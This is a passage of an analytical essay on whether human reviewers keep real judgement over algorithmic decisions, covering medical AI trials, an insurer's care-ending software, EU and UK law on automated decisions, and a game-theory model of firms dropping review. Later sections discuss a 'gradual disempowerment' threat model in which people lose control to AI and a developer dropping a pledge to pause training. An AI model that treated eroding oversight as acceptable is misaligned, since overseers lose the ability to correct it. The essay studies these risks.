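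A program that suggests a drug for high blood pressure and links to the guideline behind its suggestion may not be regulated as a medical device, because the doctor can read the guideline before she prescribes. A sepsis alarm could link to equally good evidence, but the nurse has no time to read it, so the alarm is less likely to be exempt. The AI in MASAI analyses images, so it would be a device however much time the radiologist had.

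This is a sensible principle, because if clinicians don't have time to check a program's advice when it arrives, their involvement shouldn't excuse the company from testing the program before it goes into use. But Covington notes that the FDA has not defined "time critical", so companies have some room to argue that a decision can wait. Device regulation also doesn't guarantee a trial with patients, since companies can get many devices approved by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

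A hospital should therefore do its own test as well. It could run the software for two months, recording alerts without showing them to anyone, and then check them against which patients turned out to have sepsis. It would learn how many false alarms to expect on its wards and could set the alert level accordingly. It could also decide in advance who answers an alert and how quickly.

An alert could immediately prompt a blood test and a visit from a nurse, which do little harm if the alert is false. A doctor could then examine the patient and decide on treatment. Judging the patient's condition from new evidence is more useful than trying to judge the algorithm.

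### Diagnosing and treating at the bedside

A doctor who sees a patient has more chance to correct an algorithm than someone who looks only at the scan the algorithm used, because she can ask another question or wait to see whether a symptom passes. In trials with language models, doctors have often lacked this advantage because they worked from a written case in which someone had already chosen the relevant facts.

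In one such trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it. The difference could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez calls this the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but Sánchez wrote the review alone and chose its sources selectively, so it may have missed others.

The doctors therefore had access to a tool that outperformed them and gained almost nothing from it. The trial is weak evidence of how a model would do with a real patient, who may forget to mention an important symptom. It is better evidence that giving doctors a chatbot doesn't ensure they benefit from what it can do. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and doctors would lose even more by ignoring a stronger model.

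Doctors gained more when they had to decide what to do next. Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 doctors written cases about managing patients' care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and did about as well as GPT-4 alone. They also took about two minutes longer per case, which may explain part of the gain, since doctors who think for longer may give fuller answers.

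*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied software that ran in the background during 39,849 patient visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. A language model read the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to look at its comments only when the signal was red. Doctors who later reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it.

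In this design, the clinician forms a view first, and the software interrupts only when it finds a possible problem. This takes less of her attention than a recommendation in every case. But OpenAI, which made the model, helped run the study. Patients' reports of whether they felt better didn't differ significantly between the groups, and the drop in errors in the notes may also partly reflect better note-taking.

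Doctors still follow wrong advice when making diagnoses. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 259 Swedish primary-care doctors and medical students 21 pictures of children's eardrums. In practice, a wrong answer could mean giving a child unnecessary antibiotics. Participants judged the pictures first alone and then with advice from a fictitious AI that was right on 18 of them.

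With the AI's help, accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but the AI alone would have scored 86%. On the three pictures the AI got wrong, accuracy fell from 41% to 25%. On these pictures, it fell from 56% to 36% among doctors with at least 11 years' experience, and from 35% to 17% among students.

The paper's counts of changed answers suggest that participants couldn't tell when to trust the AI. They corrected 51% of their wrong answers when the AI was right, and changed 54% of their right answers to wrong ones when the AI was wrong. These percentages are approximate, because the same counts imply an overall accuracy of 70% with AI, not the reported 75%. Participants had 30 seconds for each picture and could not test how the eardrum moved, which doctors can do in a real examination.

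Training doctors about AI may not stop them from accepting its mistakes. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors who had been taught how such systems work were still misled by a language model's errors. A clinic would probably do better to ask for the doctor's diagnosis before showing the AI's, and to make an extra examination easy to arrange when the two disagree.

### Letting software act alone

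Software already makes some narrow medical decisions by itself. Sánchez describes a system that checks people with diabetes for damage to the retina without a specialist reading the pictures. In a trial with 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, which met the FDA's targets. The system checks every patient for the same condition, and people with a positive result go on to a specialist. At a clinic with no eye specialist, the alternative to the software may be no test at all.

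In January 2026, Utah's commerce department announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software could renew that class on its own. For a renewal, a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it, so the software only has to check whether something has changed. The pilot excluded drugs with a high risk of abuse.

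The first 250 reviews test the software before it acts alone, but they may miss rare dangers. If the software makes a serious mistake once in every 500 renewals on average, there is a 61% chance that the first 250 contain none. Utah would need to keep auditing samples, and patients would need an easy way to reach a doctor. Covington notes that the FDA's new guidance doesn't address renewals by AI, leaving open how federal rules apply to them.

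### What doctors lose with practice

Colonoscopy shows both what AI can add and what doctors may lose by using it. A doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while software highlights suspicious spots on the screen. In a randomised trial that Sánchez cites, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it.

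*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined how doctors performed without AI after getting used to it. The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, some in the three months before the centres introduced AI and some in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after.

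If AI caused that fall, doctors lost about a fifth of their unaided detection rate within months. But the study compared one period with a later one and had no control group. Patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, and other things may also have changed, including how many patients each doctor saw. Sánchez treats the result as a signal from one study, not as proof.

If doctors become worse at finding adenomas without AI, the loss would matter most in a hospital where the software is sometimes unavailable. Doctors who use it for every patient may still find more adenomas overall, even if their unaided skill has declined. The hospital could ask each doctor to do some colonoscopies without AI, but those patients might miss out on its help. It may be better for doctors to look first and then turn the software on, or to practise on recorded procedures, where nobody is at risk.

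### Ending payment for further care

After an operation or a bad fall, a patient may need weeks in a nursing home before she can safely go home. Her insurer usually has days to decide how long to pay for the stay, and its staff can phone the people treating her, so lack of time is a poor reason to follow an algorithm.

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, used software called nH Predict to estimate how long such patients would need care. It compares a patient with past patients and predicts when she will be ready to leave. In November 2023, patients' families sued the insurer in federal court in Minnesota (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). According to the complaint, Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle, and the insurer stopped paying for his care after 19 days of therapy, although his doctors thought he needed more. His family then paid between $12,000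 and $14,000 a month until he died.

The same month, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health-news site STAT reported, in *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care*, that managers had set employees a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. The earlier target had been 3%.

For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an employee's average, she would have to cut other patients' stays to give one patient an extra week. Either way, the target would penalise her for using what she learned about a patient. Even if the software were excellent on average, such a target would remove the reason to have her there.

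UnitedHealth replied that it doesn't use the tool to decide what it will pay for. It said the tool helps inform families and carers about what help a patient may need, coverage decisions follow the public Medicare rules and the patient's plan, and the lawsuit has no merit. An estimate that is officially only a guide can still determine the decision if the people allowed to depart from it are punished for doing so. Whether that happened is for the court to decide.

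The families also allege that more than 90% of appealed refusals were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. The overturn rate is not the error rate for all refusals, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But the insurer has little reason to be confident in the refusals that weren't appealed, since at that rate about 998 of every 1,000 would never be reviewed.

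In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims but let the families continue with their claims for breach of contract. The insurer had told patients in its documents that its clinical staff and doctors would make these decisions. So the families can argue that they paid for human judgement and didn't get it, whether or not the algorithm was accurate.

An insurer also has a financial reason to err towards ending care too early. Suppose an extra day of care costs $500 and sending a patient home too early does harm worth $10,000, such as a second fall. Another day is worth paying for whenever the chance of that harm is above 5%. But if the insurer bears only $2,000 of the harm, it saves money by ending payment whenever the chance is below 25%. A more accurate prediction doesn't remove this conflict, so the person who decides whether to end payment shouldn't have a target based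 on the prediction.

### A role for each decision

The table gives the human role that best fits the evidence for each kind of decision.

| Decision | Human role | What software may do alone | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening scans | Read every scan before seeing the AI's marks, with a second reader for high-risk scans | Choose which scans get a second reader | Reread a random sample of low-risk scans and count interval cancers |
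| Emergency alerts | Set the alert level beforehand; examine the patient and decide on treatment | Raise the alarm and start harmless first steps | A silent test on the hospital's own patients |
| Bedside care | Decide, with advice, after forming a view | Narrow, repeated tasks with a route to a doctor | Audits, and regular practice without the software |
| Payment for further care | Decide whether to end payment; hear appeals | Approve more care | Payment continues during an appeal, and no target ties staff to the prediction |

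The human role is most likely to shrink in screening. Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest letting AI decide some scans alone, and the lowest-risk mammograms are an obvious place to start. A trial would have to compare one reader with none for those scans and follow the women for at least two years, as MASAI did. Until then, hospitals have good evidence for removing the second reader from most scans, but not for removing the first.

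The case for keeping a person is stronger when an insurer wants to end payment, even if its software predicts recovery well. A reviewer who speaks to the patient's therapist can learn, for example, that the patient lives alone up three flights of stairs, and the reviewer has days to decide.

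## Do laws that require a human reviewer preserve judgement?

Most laws on algorithm-assisted decisions restrict decisions made by software alone, require organisations to design and staff effective oversight, or let people ask for human review after the decision. To compare these approaches, suppose an official in the claims office has two minutes per file to sign or change the software's recommendation, so she gets through 240 files in an eight-hour day.

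### Limits on decisions made by software alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation may make one only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. It must usually then let her ask for a human to intervene, give her side and contest the result. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats this as a prohibition in principle, so a claimant doesn't have to object for it to apply, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

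Regulators interpret "solely" in Article 22 to include decisions with only token human involvement, because otherwise an office could avoid the restriction by having someone sign. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, quotes guidance from European data-protection authorities that oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) advised that Article 22 can still apply when a human has "rubberstamped" a decision. For a review to count, the reviewer must have the competence and authority to change the result, and must weigh all the relevant information.

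Article 22 itself sets no minimum time for a review. The official's two minutes would be evidence that she didn't weigh the whole file, but a regulator or court would have to decide from the facts whether she did.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA had only calculated the score, and the bank had formally made the decision. The CJEU nevertheless held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

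The Court relied on a factual finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The judges also worried that if only the bank's final step counted as the decision, companies could escape Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another act on it (Law360, *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). Under the ruling, the agency has to comply with Article 22 too. The Court sent the case back to Wiesbaden, where a German court had to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring (Michalsons).

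On this reasoning, if our official follows the software on almost every refusal, its score may count as the decision even though she signs the refusal. But SCHUFA concerned a score that one company passed to another, not rushed approval, and the loophole that worried the judges doesn't arise in the same way when an office runs its own software. A reviewer may also agree with almost every recommendation because the software is right.

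A Dutch case is closer to the official's situation. Uber's software flagged drivers for suspected fraud, and Uber said its staff reviewed the cases before it closed the drivers' accounts. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as solely automated.

Article 22 could leave the claimant with fewer rights after a hasty human review than she would have had with no reviewer. If the official's two minutes are just enough to count as real involvement, Article 22 does not apply at all, and she loses the right it gave her to ask for a human. She may still have an ordinary appeal under benefits law.

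In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing Article 22, partly by making clear that an automated decision can be lawful even if a person could have made it. An early compromise draft among member states dropped the change, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an article from EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The Commission had also proposed changes to the EU's AI Act, and by June 2026 the two proposals had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The AI Act changes became law in July and did not alter Article 22.

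### Duties to design and staff oversight

The AI Act regulates how organisations oversee software in a list of high-risk uses, such as helping public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits. It divides the oversight work between the software's provider and the organisation that uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the current text, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output, "disregard, override or reverse" it, and stop the system. The Commission's *Article 26* requires the office to choose reviewers with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need.

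So the official would have a clear right to disagree, much as Italy's decree on employment decisions requires real authority. But neither article mentions time or caseload. A lawyer could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to read the file. The office could cite Article 26(3) in reply, quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 26*, which preserves its "freedom to organise its own resources" in carrying out the provider's recommended oversight measures.

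The provider might be able to protect her time instead. Article 14 lets it specify oversight measures for the office, and Article 26 requires the office to follow the instructions for use. A provider that had tested its software with reviewers could write that each check needs at least ten minutes. But it has little commercial reason to do so, because offices often buy such software to save time. The office would also have some grounds under Article 26(3) to dispute the requirement.

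The AI Act's duty on automation bias is weak for a similar reason. The provider could meet much of it with an on-screen warning, which wouldn't give the official more time to review the case. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias.

The Act does regulate staffing in one case. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second check adds little if the same blurred photograph misleads both people, and the rule sets no minimum time for each check. EU or national law can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

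These duties are not yet in force. The July amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delayed them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as many medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national preparations.

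Public offices have until 2 August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. A private employer that installs screening software before December 2027 need not comply at all unless the software's design later changes significantly. The amendments left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but weakened a general duty to teach staff about AI. Organisations must now "support the development" of that knowledge, but they needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

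### A right to review afterwards

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't cover earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The ICO describes the result as "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*).

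An organisation can now let software make most of its serious decisions alone if it tells the person affected about the decision and lets her give her side, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as the health records in a disabled claimant's file.

The new law also adds the word "meaningful" to the test, so a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The same definition appears in *Automated individual decision-making (2018)*, the equivalent rules for police and other law-enforcement bodies. One law-firm article, Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI*, takes this to mean that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

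This approach gives the claims office less reason to employ someone just to sign. Suppose the software refuses 100 of 500 claims a day, and ten of the refused claimants ask for a review. Spending half an hour on each review would take five hours, while spending two minutes on each of the 500 claims would take almost 17. But the law doesn't require the office to spend half an hour on each review, and the other 90 refusals would stand without anyone checking them.

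Early evidence suggests that compliance is poor. The ICO studied more than 30 employers and found that they often relied solely on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026, and Hogan Lovells (2026) expected the final version that summer.

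The table compares what the legislation provides for the official with two minutes a file. Regulators' guidance can go further.

| | GDPR Article 22 | EU AI Act | UK rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time per file | None | None | None |
| Limit on caseload | None | None | None |
| Her power to disagree | Needed for her involvement to count | Required | Needed for her involvement to count |
| If her check is only a formality | The refusal is unlawful unless an exception applies | The office may have breached its staffing duty | The refusal can stand, but the claimant gets the four safeguards |

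Lawmakers could regulate how much time reviewers have. American rules already limit how many cervical smears a person may read in a day, and the FDA's guidance on medical software takes into account whether a clinician has time to check the software's advice.

### Green's critique

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, thinks the problem is more fundamental than missing time limits. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven precisely defines "meaningful", but together they suggest that a reviewer should be able to disagree, understand how the software works and consider all the relevant information.

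Green argues that people mostly can't do what laws requiring human review expect of them. Judges can already disagree with risk scores, and they often make worse decisions when they do. Explanations meant to help reviewers understand the software can make them trust it more even when it is wrong. Automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to check. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were.

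He traces this to a contradiction in the reviewer's job. Agencies usually adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Judging whether someone else's prediction is right can be harder than making one's own.

He also objects to review after the decision, because it relies on people who have already been harmed to ask for help, and many lack the knowledge or the means. He expects the reviewer to be no better at overriding the software than anyone else, although this is less convincing when a claimant supplies facts the software never had.

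Green's more serious charge is that requiring human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing if they used their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. Relying on the judge's discretion let the court approve COMPAS without settling whether it was accurate enough to use.

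Oversight can also shift blame from the system to the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

### Testing the reviewer before launch

Green doesn't want to remove people and let the software decide. He proposes that an agency should have to justify a system in writing before using it, starting with whether anyone should use software for that purpose at all. If the purpose is acceptable, the human role depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how far the agency can trust the software:

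| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Software is trustworthy | Mostly or only software decides | People decide, with software only if tests show that it helps |
| Software is not trustworthy | People decide, with software only if tests show that it helps | Only people decide |

The agency would also have to show that its reviewers can do their job. It would test the arrangement in a laboratory, first with members of the public, who are cheaper to recruit, and then with the officials who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the system went into use, and the agency would keep monitoring the officials afterwards. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires similar approval for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the city council has discussed their plans in public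 and approved them.

A claims office could test whether two minutes is enough time to review a claim. It could give its staff 200 old claims with known answers, allow two minutes for each, and compare their decisions with the software's. If the staff corrected five of the software's errors but introduced eight of their own, the office could not present their review as a safeguard against mistakes. It would have to give them more time, improve the software or find them another role.

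The office could cheat by allowing ten minutes a file during the test and only two afterwards, so the monitoring would have to track time per file. Public approval also takes time, and meanwhile people may keep getting worse decisions from an overworked office that could have used good software.

### Replies to Green

Green published his survey in 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal and there was less field evidence, though he acknowledged that hotline staff in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores. Since then, social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial have used a risk score without simply following it, and Swedish radiologists have filtered out some of an AI's false alarms. This evidence makes "people cannot oversee algorithms" too strong as a general rule. It also supports Green's demand for a test, because nobody could have known in advance that these reviewers would help while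 most bail judges would not.

Lawmakers could respond to Green by writing a better duty. Article 26 already covers training and authority, and a future version could add time. More time would help only if the official can use it to find errors. In the experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, extra time helped, but people were still sometimes swayed by a wrong prediction. A legal minimum of ten minutes could therefore delay some mistaken approvals without preventing them.

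Another reply is that Green judges reviewers mainly by whether they prevent errors and bias, when the law may want them for other reasons. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons, including explaining a decision and treating someone with dignity. An official who hears an appeal might do both even if she overturns correct decisions as often as incorrect ones. This is a good defence of hearings, but it doesn't justify reviews in which an official has two minutes for each file.

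Green adds that even perfect reviewers could make an unjust system harder to oppose, since its defenders could point to its low error rate. But a law can ban some uses and require good oversight of the rest. The AI Act does this, although Green thinks it bans too few uses.

A regulator could also use his test to set a minimum review time, which all three laws lack. If officials improve on the software's decisions when they spend ten minutes on a file but not when they spend two, the regulator could make ten minutes a condition of using the software and treat any faster approval as a decision by the software alone.

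## Does competition push people out of decisions?

Where the law sets no minimum time for a review, each firm decides how much review to pay for, and its rivals can influence that decision. Suppose two online lenders each have a person check the software's recommendation on every loan. The check takes a day, while the software alone could answer in a minute. The table gives illustrative profits for each lender, with lender A's first.

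| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 6, 6 | 3, 8 |
| A drops review | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

If lender B keeps human review, lender A earns 6 by keeping it too and 8 by dropping it, because borrowers who want a quick answer switch to A. If B drops review, A earns 3 by keeping it and 4 by dropping it. A therefore does better by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both drop review and earn 4 each, although they would have earned 6 each if both had kept it. Neither is faster than the other, and both lose money on bad loans that a person would have caught.

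Now suppose a regulator charges 3 to any lender that drops review, for the harm its errors do to borrowers.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 6, 6 | 3, 5 |
| A drops review | 5, 3 | 1, 1 |

A now earns more by keeping review, whether B keeps it (6 against 5) or drops it (3 against 1). Any charge above 2 would have this effect, because neither lender gains more than 2 by dropping review. But if the regulator catches only one offender in ten, it would have to charge each one it catches 30 to average 3 per offender.

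### Where the assumptions hold

The game assumes that speed or low cost wins customers, that errors mostly harm other people or appear late, and that neither firm can rely on the other to keep human review. The table below applies the first two to some of the decisions discussed so far, and to lending and software.

| Decision | Does speed or low cost win business? | Who bears the errors, and when? |
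|---|---|---|
| Online lending | Yes | Refused borrowers at once; the lender months later |
| Online retail prices | Yes | Mostly the retailer, within hours |
| Writing software | Yes | Users and future programmers, often months later |
| Screening job applicants | Somewhat, through cheaper hiring | Rejected applicants, who seldom find out |
| Ending payment for care | Yes, through lower premiums | Patients, within days |
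| Housing-benefit claims | No, the office has no rivals | Claimants, within weeks |

The game fits insurers and lenders best. It fits retail prices less well, because a retailer that mistakenly sells a television for £5 soon notices. If a firm's errors harm its own customers, it may also lose them, which gives it a reason to bring back the staff it replaced.

The third assumption is less likely to hold if firms compete year after year. A might keep review because it expects B to drop review for good if A does. Dropping review would then earn A 8 once and 4 a year afterwards, instead of 6 every year. In this game, keeping review earns A at least as much on average if the chance of another year is at least one half. But for this to work, A must be able to see whether B still reviews its loans, and a person who signs without reading looks much the same from outside as one who reads every file.

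### Which judgement competition removes

Competition can push out useful human judgement, or just the judgement that is slow or poor. Suppose a reviewer adds a day to each loan application and costs the lender £2 per application. On average she prevents £20 of harm per application, £3 of which would have fallen on the lender and the rest on borrowers. Without a rival, the lender keeps her, because she saves it more than she costs. If a faster rival appears and the delay starts to cost the lender another £4 in lost business, it drops her, because she now costs it £6 and saves it £3. This is a loss to society unless the delay cost borrowers nearly as much as the £20 of harm she prevented.

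Another lender's reviewer might override more good recommendations than bad ones, as most of the bail judges did. Competition would push her out too, and the lender's decisions would improve. A third lender might send its reviewer only the most doubtful tenth of applications. Most borrowers would then get an answer in a minute, and the lender would keep most of the useful judgement.

A drop in the number of reviewers is therefore not enough to show that competition does harm. We would also need to know whether errors increased, including errors that affect people outside the firm.

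### Faster prices

Online retailers compete partly on how quickly they can change prices. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2021) collected hourly prices from five large online retailers and found that they changed prices at regular intervals that differed between firms. According to Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?*, the fastest retailers could change prices within an hour and seemed to have software that responded to rivals automatically. They also had lower prices than slower retailers, though this may be because firms with lower costs invest more in software.

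Smaller sellers can pay for software that reprices their products quickly. In a letter to Britain's competition regulator, MacKay and Brown describe a service that charges $79 a month for hourly repricing and $249 to respond to competitors "in 90 seconds". Nobody could do that by hand for thousands of products. People still choose the pricing rules in advance, but they no longer decide each price. If they mostly copied a rival's price before, little judgement has been lost.

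In Brown and MacKay's (2023) model, simple pricing algorithms can raise prices even when firms don't collude. For example, a slow retailer has less reason to cut its price if it knows a faster rival will undercut it within the hour. Both retailers might then earn more, unlike the lenders in the game, while their customers pay higher prices.

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) tested whether people let an algorithm set their prices when they have the choice. They paired 300 participants as rival firms. In each round, both firms chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper firm if it charged no more than 4. If both charged 4, they split the customers and earned 120 each. A firm that undercut its rival by charging 3 earned 180. Each game had a 95% chance of continuing after every round, and participants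 played five games.

The algorithm had learned to charge 4 as long as both firms did. If its rival undercut it, the algorithm dropped to 1, then returned to 4 once both had charged 1. A rival would therefore earn less over two rounds by undercutting it (180 + 30 = 210) than by staying at 4 (240).

One group set prices without the algorithm. Participants in a second group could let the algorithm set all their prices for a whole game, and did so 53% of the time. Those in a third group could get recommendations from the algorithm, which they were free to override, and they chose to get them 82% of the time. In both groups with access to the algorithm, fewer participants used it as they gained experience.

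In the final game, the lower of the two firms' prices averaged 3.12 without the algorithm, 2.72 when participants could hand their pricing over to it and 2.22 when they could override it. The option to hand over pricing had raised prices in the first game. Across all five games, only the group with overrides had significantly lower prices than the group without the algorithm. Participants who hadn't adopted the algorithm, or who overrode it, often undercut their rivals. The algorithm then recommended a low price, which people tended to accept, but they often didn't go back up to 4 when it recommended that.

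In this experiment, the option to override the algorithm kept people involved and gave customers lower prices. Competition didn't push participants out of pricing decisions, and they took back more of them over time. But the algorithm had no speed advantage, because everyone clicked through the rounds in the same way with or without it, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when people are too slow to keep up.

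The group without the algorithm also gives some evidence against the game's third assumption. Its participants gradually learned to keep their prices high without any agreement. Rival lenders might learn to keep human review in the same way, though this would help borrowers, whereas high prices harm customers. However, participants saw each other's prices after every round, and lenders can't see each other's reviews.

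### Code that outruns its reviewers

Programmers usually have a colleague check a proposed change to a program, called a pull request, before they merge it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. They met the target in April 2026.

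By then the company's engineers were producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives the following rough figures.

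| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| With a person's written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that went through with no one reviewing them rose about ninefold. Reviewers also seem to have reached a limit. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled.

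The share of changes that undid earlier ones, a sign of mistakes, did not rise, so the company may have dropped mostly review that added little. But He and colleagues warn that this measure does not capture defects, outages or hard-to-maintain code. Those costs may take longer to appear, as the game's second assumption requires.

The study is good evidence that people review a smaller share of the work when AI produces it faster. It is weaker evidence about competition, because the pressure came from an internal target. The company may have set the target because it feared its rivals, but the study doesn't measure what the company would have lost by going more slowly. The company also gave engineers AI tools without spending limits, so firms with tighter budgets may see a smaller change.

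### From firms to societies

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think people could gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture, until the loss amounts to an existential catastrophe. This would not require an AI to seize power or any one breakthrough to occur.

The argument is that firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have reasons to look after people. If AI can do the work more cheaply, a firm that keeps its staff loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that relies on officials may fall behind one that automates. Each replacement can make sense to whoever makes it, but together they weaken institutions' reasons to serve people. Changes in one area can then speed up changes in another. For example, firms that no longer need many workers might lobby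 for laws that make it easier to replace the rest.

The two-firm game illustrates only one step of this process. People can stop reviewing individual decisions and still control the system. Grab, for example, stopped having staff allocate individual trips but kept its model under review. For the full argument to hold, competition would also have to push people out of setting rules, auditing and hearing appeals. Governments would also have to fail to impose anything like the charge of 3, even though voters would have good reason to demand it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that regulation and international coordination could prevent this outcome, though they expect that to take substantial effort.

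*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts such as *Gradual Disempowerment* assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. This is a serious gap, because the losses themselves could interrupt progress. If millions of people lost their incomes, firms would have fewer customers to pay for new AI, and angry voters might elect governments that restrict it. However, firms are still learning to use the AI they already have, so they could keep replacing people for years even if progress stopped.

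The pricing and code studies show people's roles changing within particular firms. This fits the theory but is far from a test of it. Better evidence would be a measured decline in people's ability to change the rules that automated systems follow, especially if the decline were faster in more competitive industries.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has explained a decision about when to train and release new models in terms close to the two-firm game. A pause would give its staff time to judge whether a model is safe and to add safeguards. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, required stricter protections for models that reached certain levels of ability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes that policy as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training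 of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up.

Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic would be in the position of the lender that earns 3 because it alone keeps review. The company also claims that the public would be worse off, which goes beyond what the game shows.

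In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gives reasons other than competition. It says that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as protection against the most capable state hackers.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay its most capable models in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead and so would lose little by waiting. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case it must do the same before going ahead. This second commitment goes against the incentives in the game, where a firm gains 2 by dropping review while its rival keeps it. If rivals are close behind and careless, the policy doesn't require a delay,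 although Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it chooses.

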